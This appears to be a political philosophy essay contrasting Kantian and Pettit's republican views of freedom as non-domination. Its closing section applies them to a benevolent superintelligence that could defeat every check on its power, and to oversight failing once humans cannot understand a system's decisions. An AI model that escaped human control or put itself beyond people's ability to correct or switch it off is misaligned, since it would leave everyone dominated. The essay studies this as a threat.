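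Pettit's example is a little too convenient for his argument. Ibsen's Torvald, who calls his wife his little skylark, plainly enjoys being above her. Even if he were the better man Pettit imagines, Nora might be grateful to him for never using his power, and Kolodny counts such gratitude as a way of submitting. Kolodny can also point out that everyone they know would still treat a wife as the lesser partner. Torvald, Nora and their neighbours would all have to think differently to end the subordination altogether, and changing the law might be the quickest way to bring that about.

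But Kolodny would then want the law changed because of its effects on what people think and feel, whereas Pettit wants it changed even if they already think and feel as they should. Pettit draws a more modest conclusion about the whole dispute than Kolodny does. He thinks they have identified two different ideals, and he quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined," meaning that each of several reasons is enough to make them wrong.

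Pettit doesn't answer on the Kantians' behalf. They might begin with the man who naps in a stranger's bed. He wrongs the owner, who never finds out, even though he doesn't rank above her. Kolodny can accept this, because he treats invasions of body and property as a separate complaint. A harder case for him is a slave owned by a city, as some were in Rome. Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to rank an individual below a collective body, so he would have to find particular people who stood above this slave, such as the officials who gave him orders or the citizens who looked down on him. For Ripstein and Pettit, the slave is unfree simply because he is at the city's disposal.

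### What to do about a man who has done nothing

These views lead to different advice about the valley. A Kantian wants the state to send a constable and set up a court, which would protect the strong man's rights as well as the family's. On this view, the state has no reason to weaken him or make him apologise for his strength. A Kantian has to accept that the power other people have within their rights, however large, doesn't in itself make the family unfree, unless it leaves the family as dependent as the destitute man.

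Pettit also wants the constable, but he would consider anything else that reliably stopped the strong man from interfering at will, such as an agreement among the other farmers to come when the family rings a bell. He can justify such protection without showing that the man has wronged anybody. But his supporters have to accept that people can lose their freedom because a strong but blameless man moves in next door, and that how much protection they need is a matter of judgement.

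List and Valentini would add that the constable himself constrains the family, even if he is well worth having. Anyone who agrees with them has to give up the idea that good laws leave freedom intact, and has to explain why Mark is freer than a slave. Kolodny might first ask how the strong man and the family treat each other when they meet. If they treat each other as equals, he can say that the family's most serious complaint is gone. Anyone who sides with him has to be content with that, even though the strong man can still walk in whenever he likes.

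## Second disagreement: interests, and whether freedom may be traded

The strong man in the valley leaves the family alone, but people who claim authority over others usually offer to look after them. Trustees, doctors and colonial governors have all defended their power by pointing to the good it does, and some were right that it did good.

### Kant on the fatherly ruler

In his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, Kant imagines a government based on "the principle of benevolence towards the people," like a father's towards his children, and calls it "the greatest conceivable despotism" (8:290–291).

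Kant is judging constitutions by the rights they leave people with, so his claim is consistent with the fact that a government that tortures people is surely worse to live under than one that spoils them. A tyrant who breaks the laws of a free country violates rights his subjects still have, whereas the subjects of a fatherly government have no rights, however well they live. According to the Kant Lexicon's entry *Despotism*, Kant elsewhere uses "despotism" for a different fault, in which the same person both makes the laws and carries them out.

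Kant argues partly that people have different ideas of happiness and keep changing them, so no law about how to be happy could be a law for everyone. That argument wouldn't apply to a ruler who knew his subjects well enough to give each of them the life they wanted. But Kant also objects to the subjects' position. They must behave "purely passively," relying on the ruler's judgment about how they ought to be happy and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Better information would improve the ruler's judgment, but his subjects would still have to rely on it.

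Kant applies the same reasoning to private masters. He says no contract can make someone stop being his own master and become like a domestic animal, which its owner can put to any use. This holds, he adds, even if the contract forbids the owner to maim or kill him.

Kant accepts the old maxim that the public welfare is the highest law of the state, but he says the welfare that comes first is a constitution under which people can seek happiness in their own way. Later in the essay he allows laws that aim at prosperity as a means of protecting that constitution, especially against foreign enemies. He objects when a ruler controls people because of the ruler's own view of what would make them happy.

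Kant could accept a town closing a cold lake to swimmers to protect the rescuers who keep having to go in after them. But if the town closes the lake because cold water is bad for the swimmers, it is forcing its own idea of their welfare on them. Kant's principle is hard to apply here because a town that wants to protect swimmers from themselves can usually cite the danger to rescuers instead.

### Interests that people avow

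On Pettit's 1997 account, power isn't arbitrary if something forces it to track people's interests. That account seems vulnerable to this argument. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, reports Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's objection that if tracking interests were enough, a benevolent dictator whose laws served the people wouldn't dominate them, even though they had no part in making or contesting the laws.

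McBride replies that Pettit also required something to force the dictator to serve people's interests. In the passage McBride quotes, interference is non-arbitrary only to the extent that something forces it to follow "the interests and ideas of the person suffering the interference." This addresses much of Kant's complaint that subjects depend on their ruler's judgment and kindness. On Pettit's test, people judge for themselves what their interests are, and their ruler has to serve those interests whether he is kind or not.

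The two accounts still disagree about cases where people's choices conflict with their interests, even as they themselves describe those interests. Suppose a woman sincerely says that her health matters more to her than swimming, but she wants to swim this morning. An official locks the gate to the lake because a court makes him serve the interests people say they have. On the 1997 wording, he seems not to dominate her. A Kantian says he has wronged her, because it was up to her to decide how to fit swimming and health into her life. Hodgson's complaint about the reliably constrained paternalist rests on cases like this.

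Pettit could answer that her "ideas" include her view of how much risk a swim is worth. But if the official has to follow that view too, he has to let her swim, and tracking her interests becomes very close to obeying her.

The change is explicit in Pettit's 2012 version, in which freedom depends on whether people control the power over them. On this version, the official dominates the woman unless she shares control over the law he enforces, even though he has good intentions and a court compels him to act on them. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit describes non-domination as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other." He now nearly agrees with Kant that serving someone's interests, however well, doesn't make it acceptable to have a master's power over them.

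Kant and Pettit can still disagree about laws that people make for themselves. Suppose the swimmers have an equal share in controlling the town, and the town votes to close the lake for their own good. By Pettit's control test, the town doesn't dominate them. But Kant would object, because he says no valid principle of legislation can rest on happiness, and he makes no exception for laws that the people themselves pass.

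Pettit can raise a different objection. He thinks a society should protect every choice that everyone could exercise and enjoy together, and many people can swim in a lake at once. But his stated reason is that people could dominate one another in any choice left unprotected, and closing the lake doesn't put a swimmer in any neighbour's power. So he can call the law unnecessary, but he would find it harder than Kant to say that it wrongs the swimmers.

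### Promoting freedom and respecting it

If domination is bad for anyone who suffers it, a state that can reduce it seems to have reason to reduce it as far as possible. Pettit accepts this, and his theory is a form of consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions or institutions by their results. The result he cares about is non-domination.

As Love reports, Pettit claims in *On the People's Terms* that promoting non-domination would also secure the other values in "an intuitive, left-of-centre" account of justice. For example, he argues in the 2024 chapter that the state should provide for hungry or homeless people because they may otherwise have to depend on a philanthropist. It should also give people a basic education and access to a lawyer. He thinks the resulting picture of a just state fits our considered judgments about justice, which was Rawls's test for a theory. If he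 is right, we don't need to add equality and welfare as separate goals and then balance them against freedom.

A goal also helps a state decide what to do when it can't do everything. A town with six constables has to choose where to send them, and Pettit can recommend the streets where they would do most to make people secure. Love says that a Kantian state should fully secure everyone's right to freedom, which gives the town less guidance. Kantians need some account of priorities here, and they can have one without giving up their main claim, because deciding whom to protect first is different from taking away one person's freedom to give it to someone else.

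Kantians rule out trading one person's freedom for greater freedom overall, because they think the state exists to secure each person's right, and that right isn't a quantity to be added to other people's. Love's objection to Pettit is that his framework can't give anyone a right against a particular form of domination, since it aims only to minimise domination overall. On the Kantian view, a relationship that violates the right to freedom is impermissible even if allowing it would prevent several others like it.

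Kant, like Pettit, has a political goal. He called perpetual peace "the highest political good" (6:355). *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains this peace as a condition in which all human beings could enjoy freedom under law and avoid wrongful force. But a Kantian ruler must pursue peace by rightful means, and may not take away some people's rights to bring the rest of the world nearer to it.

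### Ten people for forty

Imagine a town of 1,000 adults. Forty of them live on dry land where four families own all the wells. The families can cut off anyone's water, so the forty live and work as the families tell them to. The town is too weak to seize the wells, but it could build a public waterworks. Only ten people know how to find water there and keep the pumps running, and all ten prefer other work, whatever the pay.

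The council proposes to put these ten under guardians, who would decide permanently where they live and what work they do. The guardians would be kind and look after them well. Once the pumps were working, all forty could leave their masters. Assume that nothing else would free them.

| | People under a master or guardian | People under neither |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 960 |
| Under the council's plan | 10 | 990 |

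A simple count favours the plan, because it leaves 30 more people free. It would still favour the plan if the town needed 39 engineers, since 961 people would be free instead of 960.

We could refine the count by weighting each person by how much control they are under, with complete control scoring 1. If the families control a fifth of what matters in their dependants' lives, the dependants' domination is 40 × 0.2 = 8. If the guardians control everything in the engineers' lives, the engineers' domination is 10 × 1 = 10, and the plan now makes things worse. But nobody knows how to choose these weights, which is partly why Pettit avoids such sums.

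Pettit asks instead for adequate and equal security in the basic liberties. In his 2026 paper, he quotes Cicero on liberty: "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all." The council's plan fails this standard because the ten engineers would have good reason to defer to their guardians, but the town already fails it because the forty have good reason to defer to the families. The standard doesn't show which arrangement is less bad. If Pettit prefers the one with fewer unfree people, he is again counting them.

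Pettit has a better objection to the plan. In the 2024 chapter, he says that the state must protect people from private masters "without itself perpetrating domination of a public sort." If the council may put people under guardians whenever more people would gain than lose, everyone in town is exposed to that power, and anyone with a useful skill could be next. A proper count of the dominated would then have to include the other 990 as well as the ten. This gives someone who wants to promote non-domination a strong reason to reject the plan, and probably a sufficient one in any real town. But the objection depends on the council being able to do the same thing again, and it would lose most of its force if the town could somehow guarantee that this would happen only once.

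*Just Freedom* (2014) contains a stricter answer. Pettit assumes there that "the expressive egalitarian constraint always applies," so no proposal is acceptable unless it treats nobody as special and counts everyone as an equal. He means that people must have a civic status that lets them stand on an equal footing with others. The ten would lose that status, so the council could not defend itself by saying that it had counted everyone as an equal and that forty is more than ten.

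McBride thinks this constraint now works as an absolute one, much as it would in a Kantian theory, and he asks how it fits with Pettit's consequentialism. If the constraint applies only because equal standing usually reduces domination, the council should ignore it when doing so would reduce domination further. If it applies regardless, Pettit has accepted a limit on promoting freedom, which is what Kantians wanted. In his reply to Forst, Pettit suggested that even a right not to be killed might be overridden if millions of lives depended on it. So he might let a large enough number override the constraint, though forty is far fewer than the millions in his example.

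A Kantian rejects the plan whatever the numbers are. Kant says that people can lose their equality under law only by committing a crime, and the ten have committed none. Nor are they keeping the forty in bondage. The forty have a claim on the town to free them, but this doesn't entitle them to the engineers' working lives. Kant also asks whether a whole people could possibly agree to a law. He thinks they couldn't agree to a hereditary ruling class, and it is hard to see how they could agree to permanent guardianship for ten innocent adults. Drawing lots wouldn't help, because it would give everyone the same chance of ending up with a master, and Kant thinks people can't agree to have a master at all.

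The town may still ask a lot of its citizens. Kant accepts a proportional war tax on everyone, even if taxpayers think the war is unnecessary. By the same reasoning, the town could tax everyone, including the ten, to hire engineers from abroad. It could perhaps also make every adult work at the pumps for two weeks each year. Such laws burden people without putting anyone else in charge of their lives.

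But none of this works in the example, so the Kantian has to tell the forty that they must stay with their masters. This is the main drawback of treating freedom as a limit, and it gets worse as the number of people in bondage grows. If one engineer could free 900 people from bondage by working at the pumps for a year, most people would want the council to make him do it. A Kantian might call this emergency service, like conscription, rather than guardianship. That seems reasonable for a year at the pumps under a general law, but it would be much less convincing if the council also decided where he lived and whom he married.

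### Whether citizens may want more than independence

If a state disregards people's interests when it decides their rights, its citizens may seem to have little to do together. In *Between Ethics and Right*, the philosopher Garrath Williams objects to Ripstein's claim that in politics "freedom, understood as independence of another person's choice," is all that matters. Williams argues that this makes democracy only a means of securing independence and neglects the freedom people have collectively when they act as a public.

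Suppose a large majority in the town want to build an observatory together because they think the stars are worth looking at. Nobody's independence depends on it. If independence is the only proper purpose of public power, it seems they must raise the money privately or go without.

Williams answers two arguments against letting the state take on such purposes. The first concerns rightful honour, Kant's name for the duty not to make oneself a mere means for others. A citizen who has to pay for an observatory that doesn't interest him might seem to be a means to the astronomers' ends. The second is that the state can't make people virtuous by force, because it can make them pay for good causes but can't make them care about them.

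According to Williams, neither argument rules out wider public purposes, so long as the state upholds constitutional rights. This seems right about the argument from virtue, since a town may build an observatory simply because it wants one. The argument from rightful honour is harder to dismiss, because it resembles the Kantian's reason for refusing to put the engineers under guardians.

Williams proposes to develop Kant's idea of an "ethico-civil" condition, in which people share ethical ends, as a counterpart to the rightful condition. Citizens would pursue these ends through associations and institutions "without directly submitting to coercion." Kantians need not object to an observatory that the astronomers' club pays for, but an observatory that depends on taxes is the difficult case.

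Ripstein replied in 2012 that the Kantian view allows democratic purposes of this kind, but that we must understand them in relation to the formal constraints of right. Love's streetlamp example shows one way to do this. Legislators may weigh interests when they decide what rules to make, but nobody may appeal to an interest to override another person's rights. Streetlamps, however, make people safer from one another, and an observatory does not. Love also says that government should do as much as the right to freedom requires, "no more and no less," which seems to count against the observatory.

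Love and Valentini agree that independence alone doesn't settle what people own, and a better Kantian reply starts from that point. If legislation has to settle it, the reluctant taxpayer has no claim to his whole income prior to the law. A law that sets aside a small part of everyone's income for public projects helps to determine what is his, and he can use the rest as he likes. The town hasn't taken over his means for someone else's purpose, because that part of the money was never fully at his disposal. So the indeterminacy that looked like a weakness in Ripstein's theory gives citizens room to pursue shared purposes. There are still limits, since the town couldn't make a taxpayer who dislikes astronomy spend his evenings at the telescope.

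Love can also answer the charge that Kantians treat democracy as a mere instrument. She counts the right to settle such questions democratically as part of each person's innate right, though she concedes that Kant may not have thought so. *Ambiguous sovereignty*, a paper on the *Doctrine of Right*, rejects the common reading that Kant subordinates politics to law. It argues that a legal system is possible only because the sovereign exercises political judgment, so that judgment can't be subordinate to law. This would give politics a larger role in Kant than Williams finds in Ripstein, but it leaves open which purposes a sovereign may pursue.

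Williams could accept all this and still complain that Kantians only permit the observatory. He thinks acting together on shared purposes can make citizens freer, and Kantians don't explain why building the observatory together would. Pettit doesn't explain this either. Like the Kantians, he thinks his ideal of freedom is enough by itself to guide a just state, and he values popular control because it stops the government from dominating people. Citizens who control their government may build an observatory, but on his account they are no less free if they vote against it.

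## Third disagreement: how government can rule without being a master

A government can tax people for many purposes and imprison them if they don't pay. Few private masters in a modern country have as much power over anyone. Kant and Pettit both think people need such a government to protect them from one another, so each has to explain why it isn't just a more powerful master.

### Officials who act for everyone

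Kantians start from what officials are entitled to do. A landlord who evicts a tenant because he dislikes her is using his property for his own purposes. A bailiff who evicts her on a court's order may dislike her too, but he is carrying out the court's decision on everyone's behalf, under a law that gives him this power and limits it. If he also takes her piano for his daughter, he is acting as a private person and wrongs her as any thief would.

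On Ripstein's reading, the same is true of the state as a whole. *Does the Kantian state dominate?* (Gregory 2023) quotes him as holding that the public will acts "according to a public purpose," which is to secure people's independence from one another. Because a Kantian state has no other purpose, its citizens are not in the position of a slave, who is at the disposal of someone with purposes of his own.

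A chapter in Brecher and Hirsch's *Law and Morality in Kant's Political Theory* (2025) interprets the innate right as independence from laws that other people lay down. This makes the problem harder, because every statute seems to be such a law. On the chapter's account, another person's law can bind me without making me his subject if his authority rests on a principle that I lay down for myself. Kant says that only the united will of all can legislate, because in it "each decides the same thing for all and all for each" (6:314).

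Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, argues that a state can dominate people even if none of its officials does. A judge who would lose her post unless she passed a certain sentence isn't interfering at will, because the penalty for refusing is too high. But Pettit thinks that the state is also an agent, with purposes and judgments that its members form together, and that it can interfere at will through her. He can therefore agree that the bailiff isn't the tenant's master and still ask who controls the state that sent the bailiff.

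### Tough luck

Pettit thinks a government can be a master even if it rules well and its rulers are virtuous. A ruler might treat people well only because he wants historians to write kindly about him. A virtuous ruler would treat them well even if he didn't care about historians, but power could still corrupt him, or his will could fail on a particular day. His subjects would then lose their liberties, so they already depend on his will. Pettit concedes that this objection wouldn't apply to rulers who couldn't lose their virtue, but he calls that supposition "fantastical." This concession is odd because he elsewhere objects to a master's power however reliable the master is.

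In his view, citizens need control. His model is a private arrangement like the one Ulysses made with his sailors. You keep flying abroad on impulse at weekends, so you give me your passport and tell me to return it only at a week's notice.

The state differs from this arrangement in several ways, and Pettit has a reply to each. You never asked the state to take charge of anything. He answers that history has divided the world into states and nobody can now undo that, so no one is imposing the mere existence of your state on you. You also share the state with millions of other people and can't set its terms alone. He replies that anyone who demanded more than an equal share of control would be asking to dominate everyone else.

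Citizens have also never agreed on the terms, unlike you and me in the passport case. Pettit replaces agreement with a system of influence that everyone has equal access to and that pushes government in a direction everyone is ready to accept. He means that officials have to defend what they do by considerations that count for everybody, even if people weigh them differently. A minister can defend a tax by saying it will pay for hospitals, but not by saying it will fall mainly on people who vote for the other party.

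This influence must also be what Pettit calls unconditioned. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) explains that citizens don't control a government if they have influence only because it allows them to. A junta might hold fair elections because it enjoys them, and obey the results for years. Its subjects would have an equal say but no control, because the generals could stop whenever they liked. To have control, the people must be disposed to resist a government that ignores them, and the government must be anxious not to provoke them.

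Any system of this kind leaves officials some discretion, so Pettit needs to say how much control is enough. He proposes the tough-luck test, under which control is enough when people who lose by a decision can put it down to bad luck, as they might a storm, and have no reason to resent it as the work of a hostile will.

Suppose the council builds a bypass past my house, which loses a third of its value. I can reasonably call this tough luck if I had the same chance as anyone to influence the route and the mayor couldn't have sent it my way out of spite, but not if new roads always seem to end up in the district that votes against the mayor. Like the eyeball test, this test depends on the reasons people have for their attitudes, so a bad loser's resentment of every decision doesn't show that the council dominates him.

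The test is less convincing when the same people keep losing. One of Pettit's examples of an unwelcome decision is one on immigration that works against people of your religion. Members of a small religion could accept one such decision as bad luck if the government gave reasons that count for them too. After ten of them, they would have good grounds to suspect that the reasons were pretexts, even if each vote had followed the rules.

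Pettit's disagreement with the Kantian answer is clearest when he imagines a committee that governs a country and always decides on grounds that everyone accepts as relevant. Nobody can complain about its criteria, but he says the committee still dominates the people because nothing forces it to decide this way. To prevent such domination, he would hold elections, stop rich people from gaining special influence over elected officials, and give tasks such as drawing district boundaries to separate bodies. Auditors would check the officials and these bodies, and citizens could challenge any of them in the courts, in the press or on the streets.

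### The undivided sovereign

Republicans call an arrangement like this a mixed constitution. Polybius and Cicero admired it in Rome, where consuls, senate and popular assemblies shared power and could obstruct one another. Ordinary citizens took part as voters and critics, and later republicans held that citizens had to be constantly vigilant to keep their liberty.

In *Two Republican Traditions*, Pettit traces Kant's undivided sovereign to Hobbes and the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin. Both thought a state needs a single sovereign, because if two bodies share supreme power, nobody can settle a dispute between them. Rousseau gave this power to the assembled people. Pettit thinks Rousseau and Kant gave up the mixed constitution, and with it the citizens' role in contesting what government does.

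Kant's argument against a right to resist the sovereign has the same form as Bodin's. If the people had such a right, someone would have to judge when they might use it. That judge would be the real sovereign, and we would have to ask who may resist him. So Kant holds that even under a tyrannical government, subjects may write against it but not resist it. Pettit says Kant may be the only otherwise liberal philosopher who thought that people must always work within the system, however much the state dominates them.

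Pettit also tells people to work within the system, but only as far as their state is legitimate. They may vote, sue, demonstrate, or break a law openly and accept the punishment, but they shouldn't try to overthrow a state they control. If they don't control it, they may try to replace the regime, provided this wouldn't do too much harm. Ripstein softens Kant's view by distinguishing a bad state from a condition of mere violence, such as Nazi rule, to which nobody owes obedience. This distinction frees people from obeying the worst regimes, but not from obeying a benevolent despot who governs by good laws.

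The charge that Kant's sovereign is undivided needs qualification, because he separates the legislature, the executive and the courts. He calls direct democracy a despotism because it lets the people execute the laws as well as make them. Gregory denies that Kant was an absolutist at all. But Kant's three powers divide the work of government, and each makes final decisions in its own sphere (6:316), whereas the branches in a mixed constitution can block one another. For example, a court can strike down a statute, and the legislature can then start the process of amending the constitution on which the court relied.

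Kant would ask who has final authority. A republican can reply that nobody needs to have it on every question. In the United States, Congress can override a president's veto, judges can strike down what Congress passes, and Congress and the states together can overrule the judges by amending the Constitution. This can produce deadlock, which worried Bodin, but American government has mostly carried on without a single body that everyone else must obey.

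Pettit also has a logical objection to letting one assembly rule by majority vote, as Rousseau wanted. Suppose a council of three votes on whether the town needs a dam, whether it can afford one, and whether both are true.

| Member | Does the town need a dam? | Can it afford one? | Are both true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
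| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The council has contradicted itself even though each member is consistent. It could avoid this by voting on only some of the questions, but its decision on the dam would then depend on which ones it chose. So we can't find out what the people as a whole want just by counting votes on each question.

Rousseau told outvoted citizens that they had been mistaken about the general will, and that the law expressed their own will. Pettit rejects this because it depends on a dubious theory of what people "really" want. Outvoted citizens may also have good reason to think that a faction has beaten them.

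### Who controls the people?

If citizens can force a government to obey them, they might be able to force an individual too. Simpson thinks this makes republican freedom impossible. If the people are too weak to resist the state, it dominates everyone. If they are strong enough to resist it, they can also band together against any one of their number, and so they dominate everyone themselves.

Pettit might answer that the people aren't an agent and have no will to impose. Simpson replies that people can share a power without being an organisation. Holidaymakers on a beach may be able to save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain, even before they have formed it and although none of them could do it alone. Pettit needs the people to have a power like this over government, since nobody can carry out a revolution alone.

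Simpson then imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him. If one is eager to attack him, he depends on the goodwill of the other two, since either could join in. If all three are kind, two would have to turn against him to put him in danger, but he would still be wise to stay in their favor. Pettit treats currying favor in this way as a mark of unfreedom. Simpson thinks that anyone who lives among other people is in much the same position.

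In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), Lovett and Pettit give a fuller version of the point about the twenty farmers who might one day form a gang. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom could overpower her. Before two of them could attack her, both would have to want to, each would have to know that the other did, and they would need a plan known to both. In a healthy society, a man who sounded out his neighbours about an attack would take a considerable risk. So no pair of them has power over her yet.

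By contrast, a group that lacks only the wish to interfere is what Lovett and Pettit call a "capable" team, and it dominates people even if it leaves them alone. The people can be a capable team against the government, since everyone may know that if the government cancelled an election, others would support those who protested. There is no such understanding about the jogger.

This seems right about the jogger, but it is less convincing about the slave with three kind masters, who might easily agree to act together. Lovett and Pettit admit that he could have good reason to fear them, but say the power he would fear is one they might acquire. So he can fail the eyeball test although the masters as a group don't yet dominate him. They compare the test to checking whether a child's spots have gone, which shows that she is over the measles only if measles caused the spots. We should therefore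 first establish that someone has power over a person, and then use the test to ask whether she has enough protection against it. That makes it less of a test for domination than it first seemed.

An unpopular minority is a harder problem than the jogger. The majority could rally against the minority through the same newspapers, parties and meeting places it would use to resist a cancelled election. Law can make this harder, but only while the majority supports the law. Republicans answered the case of the constable in the valley by saying that a check needs to be independent only of the will it checks. That answer fails here because the majority would have to check itself.

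Simpson concludes that everyone's freedom depends partly on other people's civic virtue. Older republicans would have agreed, but Pettit can't easily do so, because he denies that self-restraint ever removes domination. He can say that a mixed constitution divides majorities and slows them down, so that few stay united long enough to be able to act together against anyone, but this may not be enough in a country with a large and settled majority.

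Neighbours who might form a gang are an easier case for Ripstein, because they aren't entitled to attack anyone. But a majority of voters, or of their representatives, is entitled to make laws that the minority must obey. A Kantian therefore has to explain why people who lose a vote are still their own masters.

### Consent on two levels

Gregory tries to explain how government can rule without being a master, and begins by rejecting Ripstein's answer. A kind master could also act only for a public purpose, using force on his slaves only to stop them from attacking one another, and he would still be their master. Dividing his power doesn't help. If three people jointly own a slave and can act only when all three agree, the slave may be treated better but is still a slave. Even a machine that dispensed perfect laws, a possibility Forst has discussed, would seem to Gregory to dominate the people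 under it.

Gregory also does not think that Pettit's shared control protects the individual, because one vote decides an election only if the others are tied. He compares the voter to a slave whose master tosses a coin and promises to follow the slave's wishes if the coin lands on its edge.

His own solution is that Kant requires everyone's agreement at two levels. The first is the original contract, which for Kant is an idea, not a historical event. It rules out any law that a whole people couldn't rationally agree to, whatever they actually want. When the German jurist Justus Möser objected that a people might well choose a hereditary nobility, Kant replied that the contract concerns what they ought to agree to. The second level is the actual vote. Kant writes that everyone with the right to vote must agree to a law of public justice, because otherwise a dispute about rights would arise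 with nobody to settle it (8:296).

Kant accepts that a majority may have to decide, since actual voters seldom all agree. But he says that everyone must agree to the principle of majority decision itself (8:297). Gregory places this agreement in the original contract. People who live under law need a way of making laws, so as rational citizens they are already committed to accepting majority decisions. A citizen who votes against a law has therefore still consented to the rule by which it passed.

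Gregory anticipates an objection from Kolodny's side. A slave owner who always asked for his slaves' consent would still be their master, because he could stop asking. Gregory answers that the owner would keep his authority if he stopped asking, whereas a state that ignored its citizens' consent would have no authority over them. This answer again relies on the distinction between power and entitlement. A state without authority may still have an army, and knowing that it was acting without right would not make its citizens safer. Someone who agrees with Pettit about the strong man in the valley won't find Gregory's answer sufficient.

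Pettit can also object that the outvoted citizen's consent is hypothetical. Gregory rejected Ripstein's answer partly because it relied on what people could have agreed to, but his own answer relies on the same thing whenever a vote isn't unanimous. If the outvoted citizen says that she never accepted majority rule, Gregory has to reply that she is committed to it whether she knows it or not, which is similar to what Rousseau said about the law itself.

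For Pettit, even real consent to an arrangement wouldn't be enough to make someone free under it. In ancient Rome, a foreigner might sell himself into slavery to live there, and his consent didn't make him free. Kant also rejects such contracts, and Gregory can add that the original contract would rule them out.

The coin is a better objection to Pettit, but he has two replies. First, he claims only that each citizen has an equal share in a system that controls the state, not that each citizen controls it alone. Second, that system includes more than voting. A single person can go to court and have a law struck down without persuading a majority. The coin is therefore a strong objection to a republic that has only elections, but a weaker one to a mixed constitution whose courts are open to everyone.

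In *Kantian-Republicanism*, an Oxford thesis, Elijah (2025) reads Kant as treating the state as our agent, so that when it gives us a law, we are giving the law to ourselves. But an agent needs authority from the person it acts for, and Elijah thinks Kant can supply this only through a special kind of consent, given outside ordinary experience. Elijah can't accept that, so he keeps Kant's idea of the state as an agent and adds the republican requirement of popular control. If this works, a Kantian needn't tell the outvoted citizen that she consented without knowing it. But the state would then represent her only as far as she and her fellow citizens actually controlled it, which is what Pettit wanted.

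### An authority that nobody can contest

Suppose a dry country's parliament, after a fair election and a proper debate, sets up an authority to share out water. Its officials follow the statute, take no bribes and favour nobody. A farmer who loses his supply may appeal to a court, and parliament may change the authority's instructions or abolish it. But the authority's calculations have become so complicated that no judge or legislator can tell a good decision from a bad one, and nobody else knows how to keep the water running. Every appeal fails, and parliament renews the authority's powers each year because it has no alternative.

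On Ripstein's account, the farmer has no master, because the officials act for everyone under a law that the right body made in the right way. Gregory can add that the farmer is committed to accepting what the majority set up. A Kantian may still worry, because people whose rights depend on a calculation that no court can check have little assurance that their rights are respected. By the two standards Mikalsen uses, such a state has authority over its citizens but doesn't rule them as well as it should.

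For Pettit, the authority dominates the farmer even if every decision it has made about him was correct. He can't put the loss of his water down to tough luck, because if the officials had wanted to ruin him, nobody could have stopped them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which is about overseeing far more capable AI systems, similarly argues that formal powers to override a decision aren't enough if nobody has the practical capacity to use them. An independent central bank is different, because legislators can change its mandate and occasionally do. The paper adds that republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, which may not help when the problem is a gap in ability.

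Kant would tell the farmer to obey, publish his complaints and press for reform. Pettit would tell him that citizens have no duty to keep to the official channels to the extent that they can't control the authority, though Pettit would presumably advise them not to overthrow it until someone else could run the water supply.

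## What each account says about benevolent AI control

On Pettit's account, the water authority dominates the farmer because nobody understands its calculations well enough to stop it. A superintelligence might put everyone in the farmer's position. Many people who worry about such a machine hope to make it "friendly", so that it keeps acting in human interests. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) uses Pettit's work to argue that friendliness would not prevent domination.

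### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, begins with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky said in 1970 that computers might one day get control, and that if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Sparrow objects that a pet with the run of the house is still at its owner's disposal. His argument has five steps:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
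2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices on an arbitrary basis, whether or not it wants to.
3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in our choices, and only its own will would make it respect our interests.
4. So it would dominate us, however well it treated us.
5. Since freedom matters a great deal, we have a strong reason not to build one.

A follower of Berlin would reject the first step. Someone who accepts Pettit's account has to accept the first two steps, so the argument depends on the third, which Sparrow defends against several replies.

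One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere only when doing so served our interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Pettit's 1997 account, which Sparrow uses, requires that people be able to contest a decision that doesn't serve their interests as they see them.

Another reply draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that AI should find out what we want and help us get it, which would make it more like a civil service than a legislature. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but he says power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason." A government has to give citizens reasons they accept, and citizens who aren't convinced have to be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People who write about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, in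 which case it would listen to us only as long as it chose to.

Sparrow can fairly borrow this assumption from the people he is criticising, since they want a friendly AI precisely because they doubt that anyone could control an unfriendly one. But because he relies on it, his argument doesn't apply to an AI system that people can reliably switch off.

The hardest objection for Sparrow is that engineers might guarantee the AI's friendliness. He admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He first says such an AI would still dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. He then says we would keep our freedom only if it *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to.

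These two remarks are hard to reconcile. An AI that can't want to harm us might still have the means to do so, and nothing but its desires would stop it. Sparrow may be thinking of Pettit's 1997 test, which the AI might pass because its design forced it to track people's interests. Pettit's later control test also depends on who controls the design. If a company's engineers fixed the AI's desires thirty years ago and nobody can change them now, the people living under it don't control it.

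Pettit made an exception for rulers who couldn't lose their virtue, but dismissed the idea as fantastical. That doesn't answer engineers who are trying to build such a ruler. I think his best answer is that people must be able to change what the AI wants, and must also be safe from what it wants now. Sparrow gives a practical reason to agree. An AI with fixed desires also has a fixed idea of our interests, and that idea may turn out to differ from ours.

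Sparrow's use of the eyeball test is less convincing. He argues that we couldn't look a superintelligence in the eye because we wouldn't be its equals. But Pettit's free citizens include rich and poor people, and presumably brilliant and dull ones. They can look one another in the eye because they have enough protection, despite their different abilities. Our relationship with a superintelligence would fail this test only if its abilities let it escape every check, which the third step already claims.

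Sparrow's conclusion is milder than his title. He allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but asks us to see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. If a superintelligence were the only way to stop a plague that would kill most of humanity, Sparrow could consistently say that we should build it and that we would lose our freedom by doing so.

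### Luck's comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and make us less free, but denies that this loss of freedom has to be bad.

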